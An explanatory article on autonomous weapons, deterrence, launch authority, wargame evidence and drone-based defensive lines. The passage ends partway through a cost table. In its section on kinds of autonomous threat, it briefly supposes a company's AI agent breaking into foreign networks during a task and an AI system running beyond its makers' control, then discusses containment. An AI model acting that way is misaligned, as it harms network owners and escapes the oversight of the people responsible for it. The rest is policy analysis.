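# Deterrence and launch authority against autonomous threats: the arguments about autonomous weapons

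## Autonomous weapons, deterrence and the authority to fire

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that protect ships and bases against incoming fire. Cheap drones and better image recognition are now spreading this ability to smaller and far more numerous weapons. Governments therefore have to work out how to deter attacks by opponents who use them, and decide who, or what, has the authority to fire back. That authority ranges from a sailor's permission to fire a ship's gun to a president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons.

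### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most people in the field start from the US military's definition. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator". A machine still cannot count as the operator under the new text, which defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

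This wording does not require artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on what the human operator does, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An old and fairly simple machine can therefore qualify. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's July 2026 essay *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

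A remotely flown drone is not autonomous in this sense, because its pilot watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon.

A homing missile is harder to classify. It steers itself, and a "fire and forget" missile needs no help after launch, but the directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous because a person has already chosen what they will hit. The person may choose a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank is not specific enough. A missile that a gunner fires at a particular column on a particular road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to search a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if the two contain identical parts. In a case described by Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but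 the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, the directive's wording doesn't settle whether a human selected them.

Software that only recommends targets does not fire, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and rank targets for an operator, as long as the operator makes the choice. But a person who chooses from a machine's list has left part of the decision to the machine. Just Security reports that AI already automates or advises on parts of the targeting process in the war in Iran, and says it is unclear how the directive would classify AI "agents" that draw up courses of action for commanders.

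Outsiders often can't classify a weapon by inspecting it, because the classification depends largely on what the human operator does. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack, a procedure that makes it semi-autonomous. The facts about the Turkish Kargu-2 are disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejects that description.

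The expert group that discusses these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) provisionally agreed on a similar description in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The description covers systems that can identify, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". The group added that a system counts even if a human has set the parameters of the target. A drone programmed in advance to recognise tanks would therefore count if it could then find, choose and attack one without an operator's intervention.

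The obvious objection to all these definitions is that they are too broad. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) note that the American one covers missile interceptors and even landmines (though the directive excludes mines from its rules), and that, read literally, it would cover a combat dog. They object more strongly to narrower definitions. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so demanding that the ministry could say it owned no such weapons and meant to build none. Other scholars have required that the machine be able to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, during use. Lundgren and Wood reply that no state could lawfully field a weapon like that, since nobody could test it properly beforehand, so the definition settles the legal argument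 in advance. They keep the broad wording but add that the weapon must be "machine-based" and must be able to do these things "if properly functioning". The second addition means that an autonomous weapon that breaks down still counts as autonomous, which seems sensible for anyone who worries about accidents.

### Where the human stands in an attack

American officers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The usual list, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", grew out of a speech that General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, gave in 1996, according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). That is, the attacker detects something, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, fires, and checks the result.

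A commander might send out a drone to destroy air-defence radars. Its antenna picks up a pulse, and its software matches the pulse to an entry in a stored library of enemy radars. A person or a machine must then decide whether to attack this radar at this place and time. The drone dives, and a second aircraft checks whether the radar has stopped transmitting. Military writers describe the human's position in this sequence as in, on or out of "the loop".

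| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Drone picks up a signal | Drone picks up a signal | Drone picks up a signal |
| Identify | Drone proposes a match; operator checks it | Drone makes the match; operator can watch | Drone makes the match |
| Decide | Operator approves this attack | Drone decides; operator can forbid it | Drone decides |
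| Fire | Drone dives only after approval | Drone dives unless the operator stops it | Drone dives |
| Assess | Operator reviews the result | Operator reviews the result | Operator may first learn here what the drone hit |

A drone with a human in the loop holds its fire unless the human approves the attack, while a drone with a human on the loop attacks unless the human stops it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the first drone is useless, but the second can still attack, with no one able to stop it. This is a large part of why armies under heavy jamming want autonomy.

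In the right-hand column, a human commander still chose the area, the hours and the library of radars. But according to an Anews explainer from November 2026, the commander may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The debate over "meaningful human control" centres on whether that earlier choice gives people enough control, and the two sides also disagree about what the standard means.

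Sources use these labels differently. The Congressional Research Service uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human "in the loop", while the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses it for systems with a human on the loop. The Pentagon counts a weapon under human supervision as autonomous because it can attack without further input.

### When the supervisor has only seconds

A human on the loop can in principle veto an autonomous weapon's decision to fire, but the value of that veto depends on how much time there is to use it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. In that time a sailor would have to see that the ship's gun had chosen a target, work out whether the target was a missile, and reach the switch. If forty drones arrive within a minute, the supervisor has an average of a second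 and a half for each.

*Warfare* illustrates this with a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving inside a set area. Its commander can switch it off but is hardly in charge of each shot, and the entry concludes that "on" and "out of" the loop differ only in degree. It puts two other weapons in the same class: the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Both may allow for human control, but no person can monitor and react as fast as they do. The entry gives no measurements of reaction time, but the arithmetic above suggests that few are needed to support this claim.

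The Pentagon defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Read strictly, this means operators must have enough time to intervene, so a stop button alone isn't enough. The same gun could meet the definition with one slow aircraft on the radar and fail it during a mass attack, when its crew would most want to leave it on automatic. A better test than the presence of a stop button is whether a trained person could notice a wrong target and stop the weapon in the time available.

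### Denial, punishment and credibility

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by changing what the opponent expects to follow. A simplified version of the attacker's reckoning is that an attack looks worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is what success would be worth, *C* is the cost of mounting the attack, *q* is the chance that the victim retaliates, and *R* is the harm that retaliation would do. All five are the attacker's estimates and may be badly wrong.

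Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by lowering its chance of success and increasing the losses the attacker would suffer in trying. Taiwan buys sea mines and truck-mounted anti-ship missiles so that planners in Beijing will doubt that an invasion fleet could cross the strait. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation without reducing the attack's chance of success. Britain keeps a submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times, which could not stop a warhead heading for London but could destroy the attacker's cities in response.

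A threat of punishment is credible when the opponent believes that the defender both *can* and *will* carry it out. In the formula, even a severe *R* deters nobody if *q* is close to zero. In 2012 President Obama described the use of chemical weapons in Syria as a "red line". No one doubted that American aircraft could reach Damascus. A year later a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near the city, and the United States settled for an agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead of striking. Critics still cite the episode as a case in which a state clearly had the means to punish but its will to do so was in doubt. The opponent must also believe that it will be spared if it holds back, since a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to refrain.

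Deterrence by denial depends less on the adversary believing in the defender's resolve than deterrence by punishment does. Mines work even if leaders in Taipei waver, and an interceptor that fires automatically requires no act of political courage. This is one attraction of automated defences, but it also raises the question of who has authorized them to fire.

### Engagement authority, launch authority and the decision for war

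Engagement authority is the right to order fire at a particular target with a conventional weapon. Governments and senior commanders pass it down the ranks through rules of engagement, which set out what a ship's captain or the officer in charge of an air-defence battery may shoot at and in what circumstances. They can also *predelegate* it, which means giving it in advance, under stated conditions, to a subordinate or a machine. A captain who switches a defensive gun to automatic is predelegating authority to the gun, and makes that decision before there is a target.

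Launch authority is the right to order the use of a nuclear weapon, and states restrict it much more than the authority to fire other weapons. In the United States it belongs to the president, who needs no one else's consent. Officers below the president authenticate the order and carry it out.

The decision to go to war is separate from both of these. It is political and belongs to governments and, in many countries, to parliaments. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, though presidents have often used force without a declaration. A captain who shoots down a drone hasn't taken the country to war, and a country can fight for years without using its nuclear weapons. But a decision to fire can force a government to decide whether to go to war. If a machine fires after a two-second calculation and the target turns out to be a nervous neighbour's drone or an airliner,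 ministers may face a crisis they did not choose.

### Three kinds of autonomous threat

An autonomous threat, as distinct from an autonomous weapon, is an attack by machines that choose their own targets or actions. The right response depends on how the attack begins.

**A state orders the attack.** Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, as able to pick and strike targets without an operator. Even if the V2U chooses its own targets, people in Moscow decided to go to war. They have things to lose and can make the calculation described above, so a defender can still use both denial and punishment to deter them. This case also includes armed groups that send out autonomous drones, because their leaders gave the order, although a defender may struggle to find them.

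**The machines malfunction or exceed their orders.** Directive 3000.09 lists causes including coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unanticipated situations. It calls the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack an "unintended engagement". No leader decided to attack in this case, so there was no decision for a threat of retaliation to deter, and carrying out the threat could turn an accident into a war. The defender needs to stop the machines and quickly reach their owner to get the rest switched off. Threats have some use earlier, because a state that expects to be punished for accidents has a reason to test its weapons.

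**No state directs the AI system.** A company's AI agent might break into foreign networks while pursuing a task, or a system might keep running on computers its makers no longer control. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is little help here, because the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. There is no capital to threaten, and whether a threat could sway the system itself is an open question. Denial still works, through secure networks and guarded weapons. Beyond that, the response looks more like containment than deterrence. It involves cutting off the system's computing power, money and access, usually with help from companies and governments in the countries that host the hardware. Bombing those countries would punish people who may be victims themselves.

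Forty drones crossing a border look the same on radar whether a general sent them, a software fault released them or an intruder took over their controls, and in the first minutes a defender may be unable to tell which happened. Shooting them down is reasonable in every case, and a commander with engagement authority can order it at once. Retaliation is reasonable only in some cases, and it has to wait until someone knows who, if anyone, gave the order. A government that launched the drones on purpose can exploit this delay by claiming they malfunctioned.

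## Deterring an opponent that fights with machines

Machines change an attacker's reckoning in two places. They reduce what the attacker loses in the attack itself, and they can make it harder for the victim to work out who sent them. Both effects are easier to see with a slightly different set of letters. A calculating attacker goes ahead when

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C* + *L*

The gain is now *B* and the punishment *C*, and *L* is the attacker's own losses of people, aircraft and money. The chance of success is still *p*, but *q* is now the chance that the victim both identifies the attacker and punishes it.

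### The same raid with and without pilots

Suppose a government is thinking of raiding a neighbour's radar station. The numbers below are invented and share one arbitrary scale.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain, *B* | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of being identified and punished, *q* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Punishment, *C* | 50 | 50 |
| Attacker's own losses, *L* | 20 | 5 |
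| Expected gain, *p* × *B* | 50 | 50 |
| Expected cost, *q* × *C* + *L* | 60 | 30 |
| Decision | Stays at home | Attacks |

Either change alone would have been enough. Cutting *L* to 5 with *q* still at 0.8 lowers the expected cost to 45, and so does cutting *q* to 0.5 with pilots still flying the raid.

*L* includes the effort of rescuing downed crews as well as dead pilots and wrecked aircraft. After an American F-15E went down over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. The loss of a drone would not prompt such an operation. How much an attacker saves by using machines depends on how much it minds losing people. Sacks (2023) makes this point about militaries that value human life highly in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons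 Systems Deterrence*. A government that readily sacrifices its soldiers already has a low *L*.

*q* is less certain to fall. Drones leave no pilot to capture and question, so a government can more easily deny a single raid. But Russia sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count, and Ukraine knew who had sent them.

The defender could deter the drone raid by pushing *p* below 0.3, *q* above 0.9, *C* above 90 or *L* above 25. Raising *L* fivefold is hard when the attacker's machines are cheap. To raise *C*, a government can threaten whatever it likes, but few will believe a threat of massive retaliation for a raid that killed no one. If doubling the punishment halves the chance that anyone carries it out, the defender has gained nothing. Raising *q* requires sensors that can trace drones to their launch sites and a government willing to act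 on the result. Lowering *p* is deterrence by denial, which is the purpose of defensive lines built on drones.

Two partial measures can together deter the attacker again. If the defender lowers *p* to 0.4 and raises *q* to 0.75, the attacker expects to gain 40 and lose 42.5, so it doesn't attack.

### Machines cannot be talked out of it

Deterrence works by persuasion, which a defender can try on a president, a general or a militia leader, but not on a drone, which has nothing to lose. If no state ordered the attack, there may be no one to persuade.

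A defender can still act after an Israeli Harop drone is launched. The Economist's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* (2019) describes the drone circling unsupervised above the battlefield. If an air-defence radar locks on to it, the drone follows the signal to its source and explodes. Otherwise it eventually flies to a base and lands, so a radar crew can survive by leaving the radar off. But the crew is then hiding, with its radar out of use, which probably suits the commander who launched the Harop.

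Whether the sender can recall a weapon depends mostly on the radio link. CSIS points out that terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth can cut that link, as can jamming. A weapon built to continue after losing the link will do so even if the sender now wants to call it off. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want human commanders to keep the ability to redirect or stop such a system's actions. That is reasonable, but a jammer blocks orders to stop as well as orders to attack. A drone that returned home whenever it lost contact would solve this problem, but the enemy could then easily defend against it by jamming the link.

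It is unclear how far designers have got. CSIS writes that no one has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, and that Russia's V2U is the closest, but later in the same essay it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

A threat therefore has to reach the people in charge before they release the weapons, because afterward even a threat that changes their minds may come too late. If a president launches two hundred drones with no radio link and loses his nerve twenty minutes later, he can't call them back. The victim then has to decide whether to believe him when he phones to say he has backed down, even though his drones are still hitting their targets. Warnings can also fail if a machine receives them, a concern that a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame raised.

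### Schelling on commitment and chance

Much of the theory of threats comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who set it out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He started from the problem that carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it. When deterrence fails, the attack has already happened, and retaliation may only make things worse. The opponent can foresee this and ignore the threat.

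One way around this is for the defender to commit itself by deliberately giving up the ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows the army will have to fight. A commitment deters only if the enemy knows about it. Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, lists two milder versions that the political scientist James Fearon described. Leaders can tie their hands by staking their political standing on a response, or sink costs by paying in advance to station forces abroad.

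Some threats are so terrible that nobody would believe a government would deliberately carry them out. Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance" for these cases. The government does something that makes war somewhat more likely, and the opponent can remove the danger by giving way. Suppose a disputed island is worth 10 to a government, which would lose 200 in a war. It would never choose war over the island, but it might accept a 3 per cent chance of war, an expected loss of 6. An opponent who also values the island at 10, but would lose 500 in a war, can't sensibly accept more than a 2 per cent chance and should back off first.

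During the Cold War, Sacks writes, chance came from people, such as a commander who might do something rash. Autonomous weapons add the unpredictability of software. They also offer a new kind of commitment, because a government can openly switch its weapons to automatic so that no human decides whether to fire. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of unmanned vessels coded to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the vessels work reliably and whether the approaching navy understands that they do.

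| | The approaching navy understands | The approaching navy does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The vessels work reliably** | "Tripwire deterrence": both sides know where the line is and what will happen there | "Single-side uncertainty": the navy may sail into fire it did not expect |
| **The vessels are unreliable** | "Tripwire bluff": the navy fears vessels that might not fire | "Brinkmanship deterrence": neither side knows what will happen |

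Sacks considers the top left case the most stable, which seems right. The bottom right label is too favorable. Schelling's gamble works because the opponent knows the risk is rising and how to reduce it. A captain who doesn't realize the blockade is automated knows neither, and may be killed without having been deterred.

The top left case has a problem too. Unlike burning a bridge, switching the vessels to autonomous control may be reversible. If officers can return them to manual control, the opponent may sail up to the line and wait for the officers to back down. If they can't, they have no way to spare a ferry that drifts across the line with a broken rudder.

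Leaders may not want this kind of commitment anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that they generally avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons. CERL's *Automation in nuclear launch systems may increase coercive power of nuclear weapons* reports that he and Joshua Schwartz found automated nuclear threats more credible but also riskier.

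### Whether machines make a threat weaker or stronger

Two opposing views of threats backed by machines each contain some truth. One holds that such a threat is weak, because a government that risks no lives hasn't shown that it cares. The other holds that it is strong, because a government gives up little by using machines, and they are certain to carry out their instructions.

The first view is about what an opponent can learn from a deployment. Suppose the opponent thinks there is an even chance that a government would really fight for its ally. A government that would fight has a 60 per cent chance of sending troops in advance, and one that wouldn't has only a 10 per cent chance, because it doesn't want soldiers to die for something it won't defend. When troops arrive, the opponent should raise its estimate from 50 to about 86 per cent. Robots are so cheap to send that the figures might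 be 90 and 70 per cent instead. Their arrival moves the estimate only to about 56 per cent. (These numbers are invented too.)

The second view is that, when the time comes to act, a government that wouldn't risk pilots over a border raid might well send drones. In *Wargame of Drones*, the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites Jason Lyall's version of this argument, in which cheap drones help states threaten punishment and tempt them to reopen frozen conflicts.

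But a reprisal that is easy to order is usually a small one. In the radar example, a drone reprisal that inflicted a loss of 20 and was 95 per cent certain would add 19 to the attacker's expected losses. Together with the 5 the attacker already loses, that makes 24, far below the expected gain of 50. The argument also assumes that the reprisal is nearly certain, but a human who has to approve it can hesitate. A government could remove the need for approval, but it would then give up control over its own escalation.

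Machines mostly help with small threats. They help much less with a promise to fight a long war for an ally, because a country that sends drones first still has to fight the rest of the war.

### What officers did after losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg used wargames to test how much the loss of a crew affects a state's response to losing an aircraft. In autumn 2017, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and at Harvard, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), his earlier account of the games, describes the fictional crisis. Katunia, an autocratic state, has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of Dakastan, a US ally. Each team played the planning staff at a US air operations centre and had thirty minutes to recommend a response. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams had lost a Predator drone, and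 the other three had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people on board.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. "The gloves are off," said an army colonel on one of these teams. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended a strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. These teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher alert level or a show of force near the border.

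Still, the drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that a weak response to the loss would invite further attacks, perhaps on aircraft with people in them. One team threatened to use force next time.

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim statistical proof. But all three teams in the crewed group bombed Katunia, and none of the others did. If those three would have bombed it whatever they lost, random assignment would have put them all in the crewed group only once in 35 tries.

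He then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar story. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site, and on average picked milder ones when the lost aircraft was a drone. The difference remained even when the comparison was with a pilot who survived and was rescued or captured, so deaths can't explain all of it.

These results may not generalize far. The players were Americans with military experience, and elected leaders might care more about public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to respond to its next move. The Predator was also cheaper than the MC-12, at just over $4 million against $17 million, and old enough that one player suggested Katunia was helping to retire the fleet. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to lose patience if its losses mount, especially if it has few drones.

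For deterrence, the biggest limit of the games is that the machine was the target, so no player had to respond to a machine that had killed someone. The Predator was also remotely piloted, so the games tested the absence of a crew but didn't test autonomy. Families whose sons are killed by an autonomous drone are unlikely to be calmer because no one was flying it. The experiments are evidence of what may follow if a defender shoots down an intruding drone, but they don't show that a state can attack people with drones and expect mild retaliation.

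Mild responses also have a drawback. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to grow. Boston University's account of a talk on the book, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, describes this as moral hazard, in which leaders start more confrontations because they have less to lose. Whether drones raise or lower the overall risk of war depends on the size of each effect, which nobody knows. If ten incidents a decade each carry a 4 per cent chance of war, the expected number of wars is 0.4. Twenty drone incidents at 1 per cent each would lower it to 0.2, but fifty would raise it to 0.5.

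### The Global Hawk in 2019

The best-known real case began on 20 June 2019, when an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Shahla, Fattah and Talev (2019) reported that day that the United States said the drone was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz, while Iranian media said it was in Iranian airspace.

American forces prepared to strike three sites. President Trump said he stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. In an interview reported by Fortune (2019), he said he didn't think this was proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone, and that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead, and Trump said in tweets collected by USIP that it had also added sanctions.

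This resembles the wargame, but The World (2022) overstates the evidence when it concludes that the absence of a crew prevented a wider war. The main evidence is Trump's own explanation, and Shear, Cooper and Schmitt (2019), in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’*, found it unclear why he would have received a casualty estimate so late. Trump had also long opposed getting drawn into a Middle Eastern war, so he may have been looking for a reason to stop. By his account, the loss of a machine still brought the United States within ten minutes of killing 150 people.

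Lin-Greenberg also compares Russia's responses to two Turkish attacks on its aircraft. Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison suggests that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, but the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had destroyed in two months, which may also explain the stronger response.

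### Robot sentries as a tripwire

A tripwire force is a small body of troops placed where an invader would have to kill some of them, so that their deaths commit their country to respond. It is too small to stop the invasion itself. Glenn Snyder, an American deterrence theorist, compared such troops to a plate-glass window that the attacker must smash. Sacks gives the example of the army brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. The brigade could have made it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war, even though it could not have held the city against the Soviet army.

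The argument depends on how people react to deaths. When soldiers are killed, voters get angry, allies watch to see whether the promise holds, and a government that does nothing looks weak. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the loss of machines creates much less of this pressure. If the Berlin brigade had been made up of robots, Soviet leaders could have destroyed them and offered to pay for the damage.

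Sacks's "tripwire" of automatic vessels works differently from the Berlin brigade. An attack on the brigade would have started a war with the United States, whereas crossing Sacks's line sets off only the weapons. Once the vessels have fired and the enemy has sunk them, the government that deployed them has lost only hardware and still has to decide whether to fight.

Even the deaths of soldiers don't guarantee retaliation. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon ordered a large mobilization but never retaliated. Tripwire forces make retaliation more likely, but a potential invader has to guess by how much.

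Robots can still watch a border, slow an attacker down and destroy a good part of the invading force, which is deterrence by denial. They can also free soldiers from duties that don't need people. But an ally that wants the commitment of a larger power should be wary of an offer to replace a battalion with a few thousand drones. The drones might well fight better, but the larger power would find it easier to abandon them. A mixed force, with enough soldiers stationed among the machines that an attacker can't avoid killing some, would keep most of the drones' fighting strength and most of the larger power's commitment.

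### A commitment that nobody can see

Anyone can count the soldiers in a tripwire force. Horowitz argued in his 2019 paper *When Speed Kills* that autonomy is much harder to observe. Whether a weapon chooses its own targets depends largely on software, so a rival who photographs or even captures one may not learn how its owner uses it. In a talk on the paper, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on the speed of these weapons and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. A rival can't directly see how much of that control an owner has kept.

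This undermines the commitment that Sacks describes. If a navy announces that its blockade is on automatic, the opponent may ignore the announcement even when it is true, because it knows that a navy with its vessels on manual would say the same thing. Reassurance is also harder, because a government that keeps a human in the loop can't easily prove it to a nervous neighbour.

A nuclear arms treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that AI has no equivalent test, and that the methods researchers use to look inside neural networks are too immature to settle a dispute. Even a perfect inspection might not help for long, since the owner could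 install different software the next day. Horowitz, quoted in Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*, has called limits on autonomous weapons "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques".

States can only partly prove to rivals that their weapons will fire without human approval. Sacks suggests showing off a new autonomous weapon in a large exercise, so that rivals see it work and suspect that its owner has better ones hidden. The exercise would prove that the weapon can fire on its own, but not that anyone has switched it to automatic in a crisis. It would also let rivals study the weapon and prepare countermeasures.

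In his 2026 article, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could help a government explain an accident before its neighbour retaliates, but it wouldn't let either side check whether the other's weapons were operating autonomously.

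## Defensive lines and standing forces built on drones

A government that doubts anyone will believe its threats can still make an attack less likely to succeed. Several governments hope to do this by lining a whole border or coast with large numbers of cheap drones. Ukraine has been fighting from behind such a line since 2025.

### How a drone-held line works

What politicians call a "drone wall" is mostly open ground that drones watch. Ukraine's Drone Line is a strip about 15 kilometres deep along the front, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Ditches, concrete blocks and mines slow vehicles down or push them onto a few roads. Reconnaissance drones spot them there, and pilots several kilometres away steer small attack drones into them by video. A truck that has stopped at a ditch is an easy target for the drones,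 and the drones make it harder for engineers to clear a path through the mines.

Both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to control drones. They get around each other's jamming by changing frequencies, controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, or using software that lets a drone finish its attack after losing the link.

Defences against drones overhead use radars and microphones to detect an approaching Shahed, Russia's Iranian-designed attack drone, and software to combine the detections into a track. A nearby crew launches an interceptor drone, and its pilot flies it along the track until the Shahed appears on camera. The pilot then rams the Shahed or sets off a charge beside it. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor, reportedly exceeds 300 km/h and has a range of about 25 kilometres. Newer networks let one crew pass a target to the next.

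Little of this is autonomous so far. The officer who commands drone operations in Lazar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard unit, told Military Times that his pilots mostly fly by hand because the AI features sometimes don't work. He most wants better radar. The line also depends on communications that other people control. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, which also disconnected some Ukrainian units and left them unable to intercept anything.

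Drones themselves seem to be less scarce. Ukrainian units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, or over 40,000 a month, yet interceptors flew only about 6,300 sorties in February. Units may have been building up reserves, or the two figures may count different things. But the gap fits the officer's complaint, since an interceptor goes unused without a radar track and a rested crew.

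A defensive line costs money even if nobody attacks it. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, estimates in *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that a layered drone defence for a typical American military base would cost about $74 million to equip and at least $5 million a year to support. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported from the same study that the military might have to replace the equipment every four to five years as drones change. Replacement would then cost $15 million to $18 million a year, about three times the cost of upkeep.

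### The salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, devised a simple model in the 1980s for fleets that fire missiles at each other. It works for drones as well:

*defender's losses* = (*shots arriving* − *shots stopped*) ÷ *hits needed per target*

Only accurate shots count as arriving, and losses can't fall below zero or exceed the number of targets. Suppose a defender has ten radar stations, two hits destroy a station, and its crews can stop 90 drones in one attack.

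| Drones arriving | Drones stopped | Hits | Stations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 |

An attacker who sends 90 drones destroys no stations, but 100 drones destroy half of them and 110 destroy them all. A defender near the limit of what its crews can stop also gains from a small improvement, since stopping ten more drones would save five stations. But neither side knows exactly where that limit is until the attack comes.

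The attacker also chooses when to concentrate its launches. Russia launched 6,462 Shahed-type drones in March 2026, an average of 208 a day, but sent 942 in one 24-hour period. Siegel's *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies* takes these figures from a counter-drone company's document. A defence that could stop 300 drones a day would have spare capacity on the average day but would let 642 through on the worst one.

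Decoys make it easier to overload the crews. Military Times cites a Ukrainian estimate that foam and plywood drones make up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks. If 37 of the 110 drones in the last row were decoys and the crews could identify them, they would only have to stop the 73 real drones and would lose nothing. If they couldn't, about 13 real drones would get through and destroy six or seven stations. Better sensors can therefore help more than many extra interceptors.

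Real defences fail less abruptly than in the table. An interceptor can miss the first drone of the night as easily as the ninetieth, so some drones get through long before the crews run out. The hits would also be uneven, with some stations taking four and others none.

Russia's newer drones are harder to stop because they fly faster. Its jet-powered models reach 650 km/h, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee said in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). At that speed a drone covers a kilometre in under six seconds. Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026) reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which are truck-mounted gun crews, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Six seconds is too short to ask a superior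 for permission, so either the crew must be authorised to fire on its own decision or the gun must fire automatically.

An ordinary Sting interceptor can't chase down a jet drone that flies twice as fast, so its crew must get it in front of the target early. Even so, Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of jet drones by late September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

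### What each side pays

Cost exchange compares what the defender spends to stop an attack with what the attacker spends to make it. For a single drone the ratio is

(*price of one interceptor* × *shots needed per kill*) ÷ *price of the attacking drone*

CSIS estimates that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000. CBO estimates that a Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, and the table uses the midpoint of that range.

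| Defender's weapon | Price per shot | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Cost exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, one shot | $4 million | 1 | $4 million | 114 to 1 |
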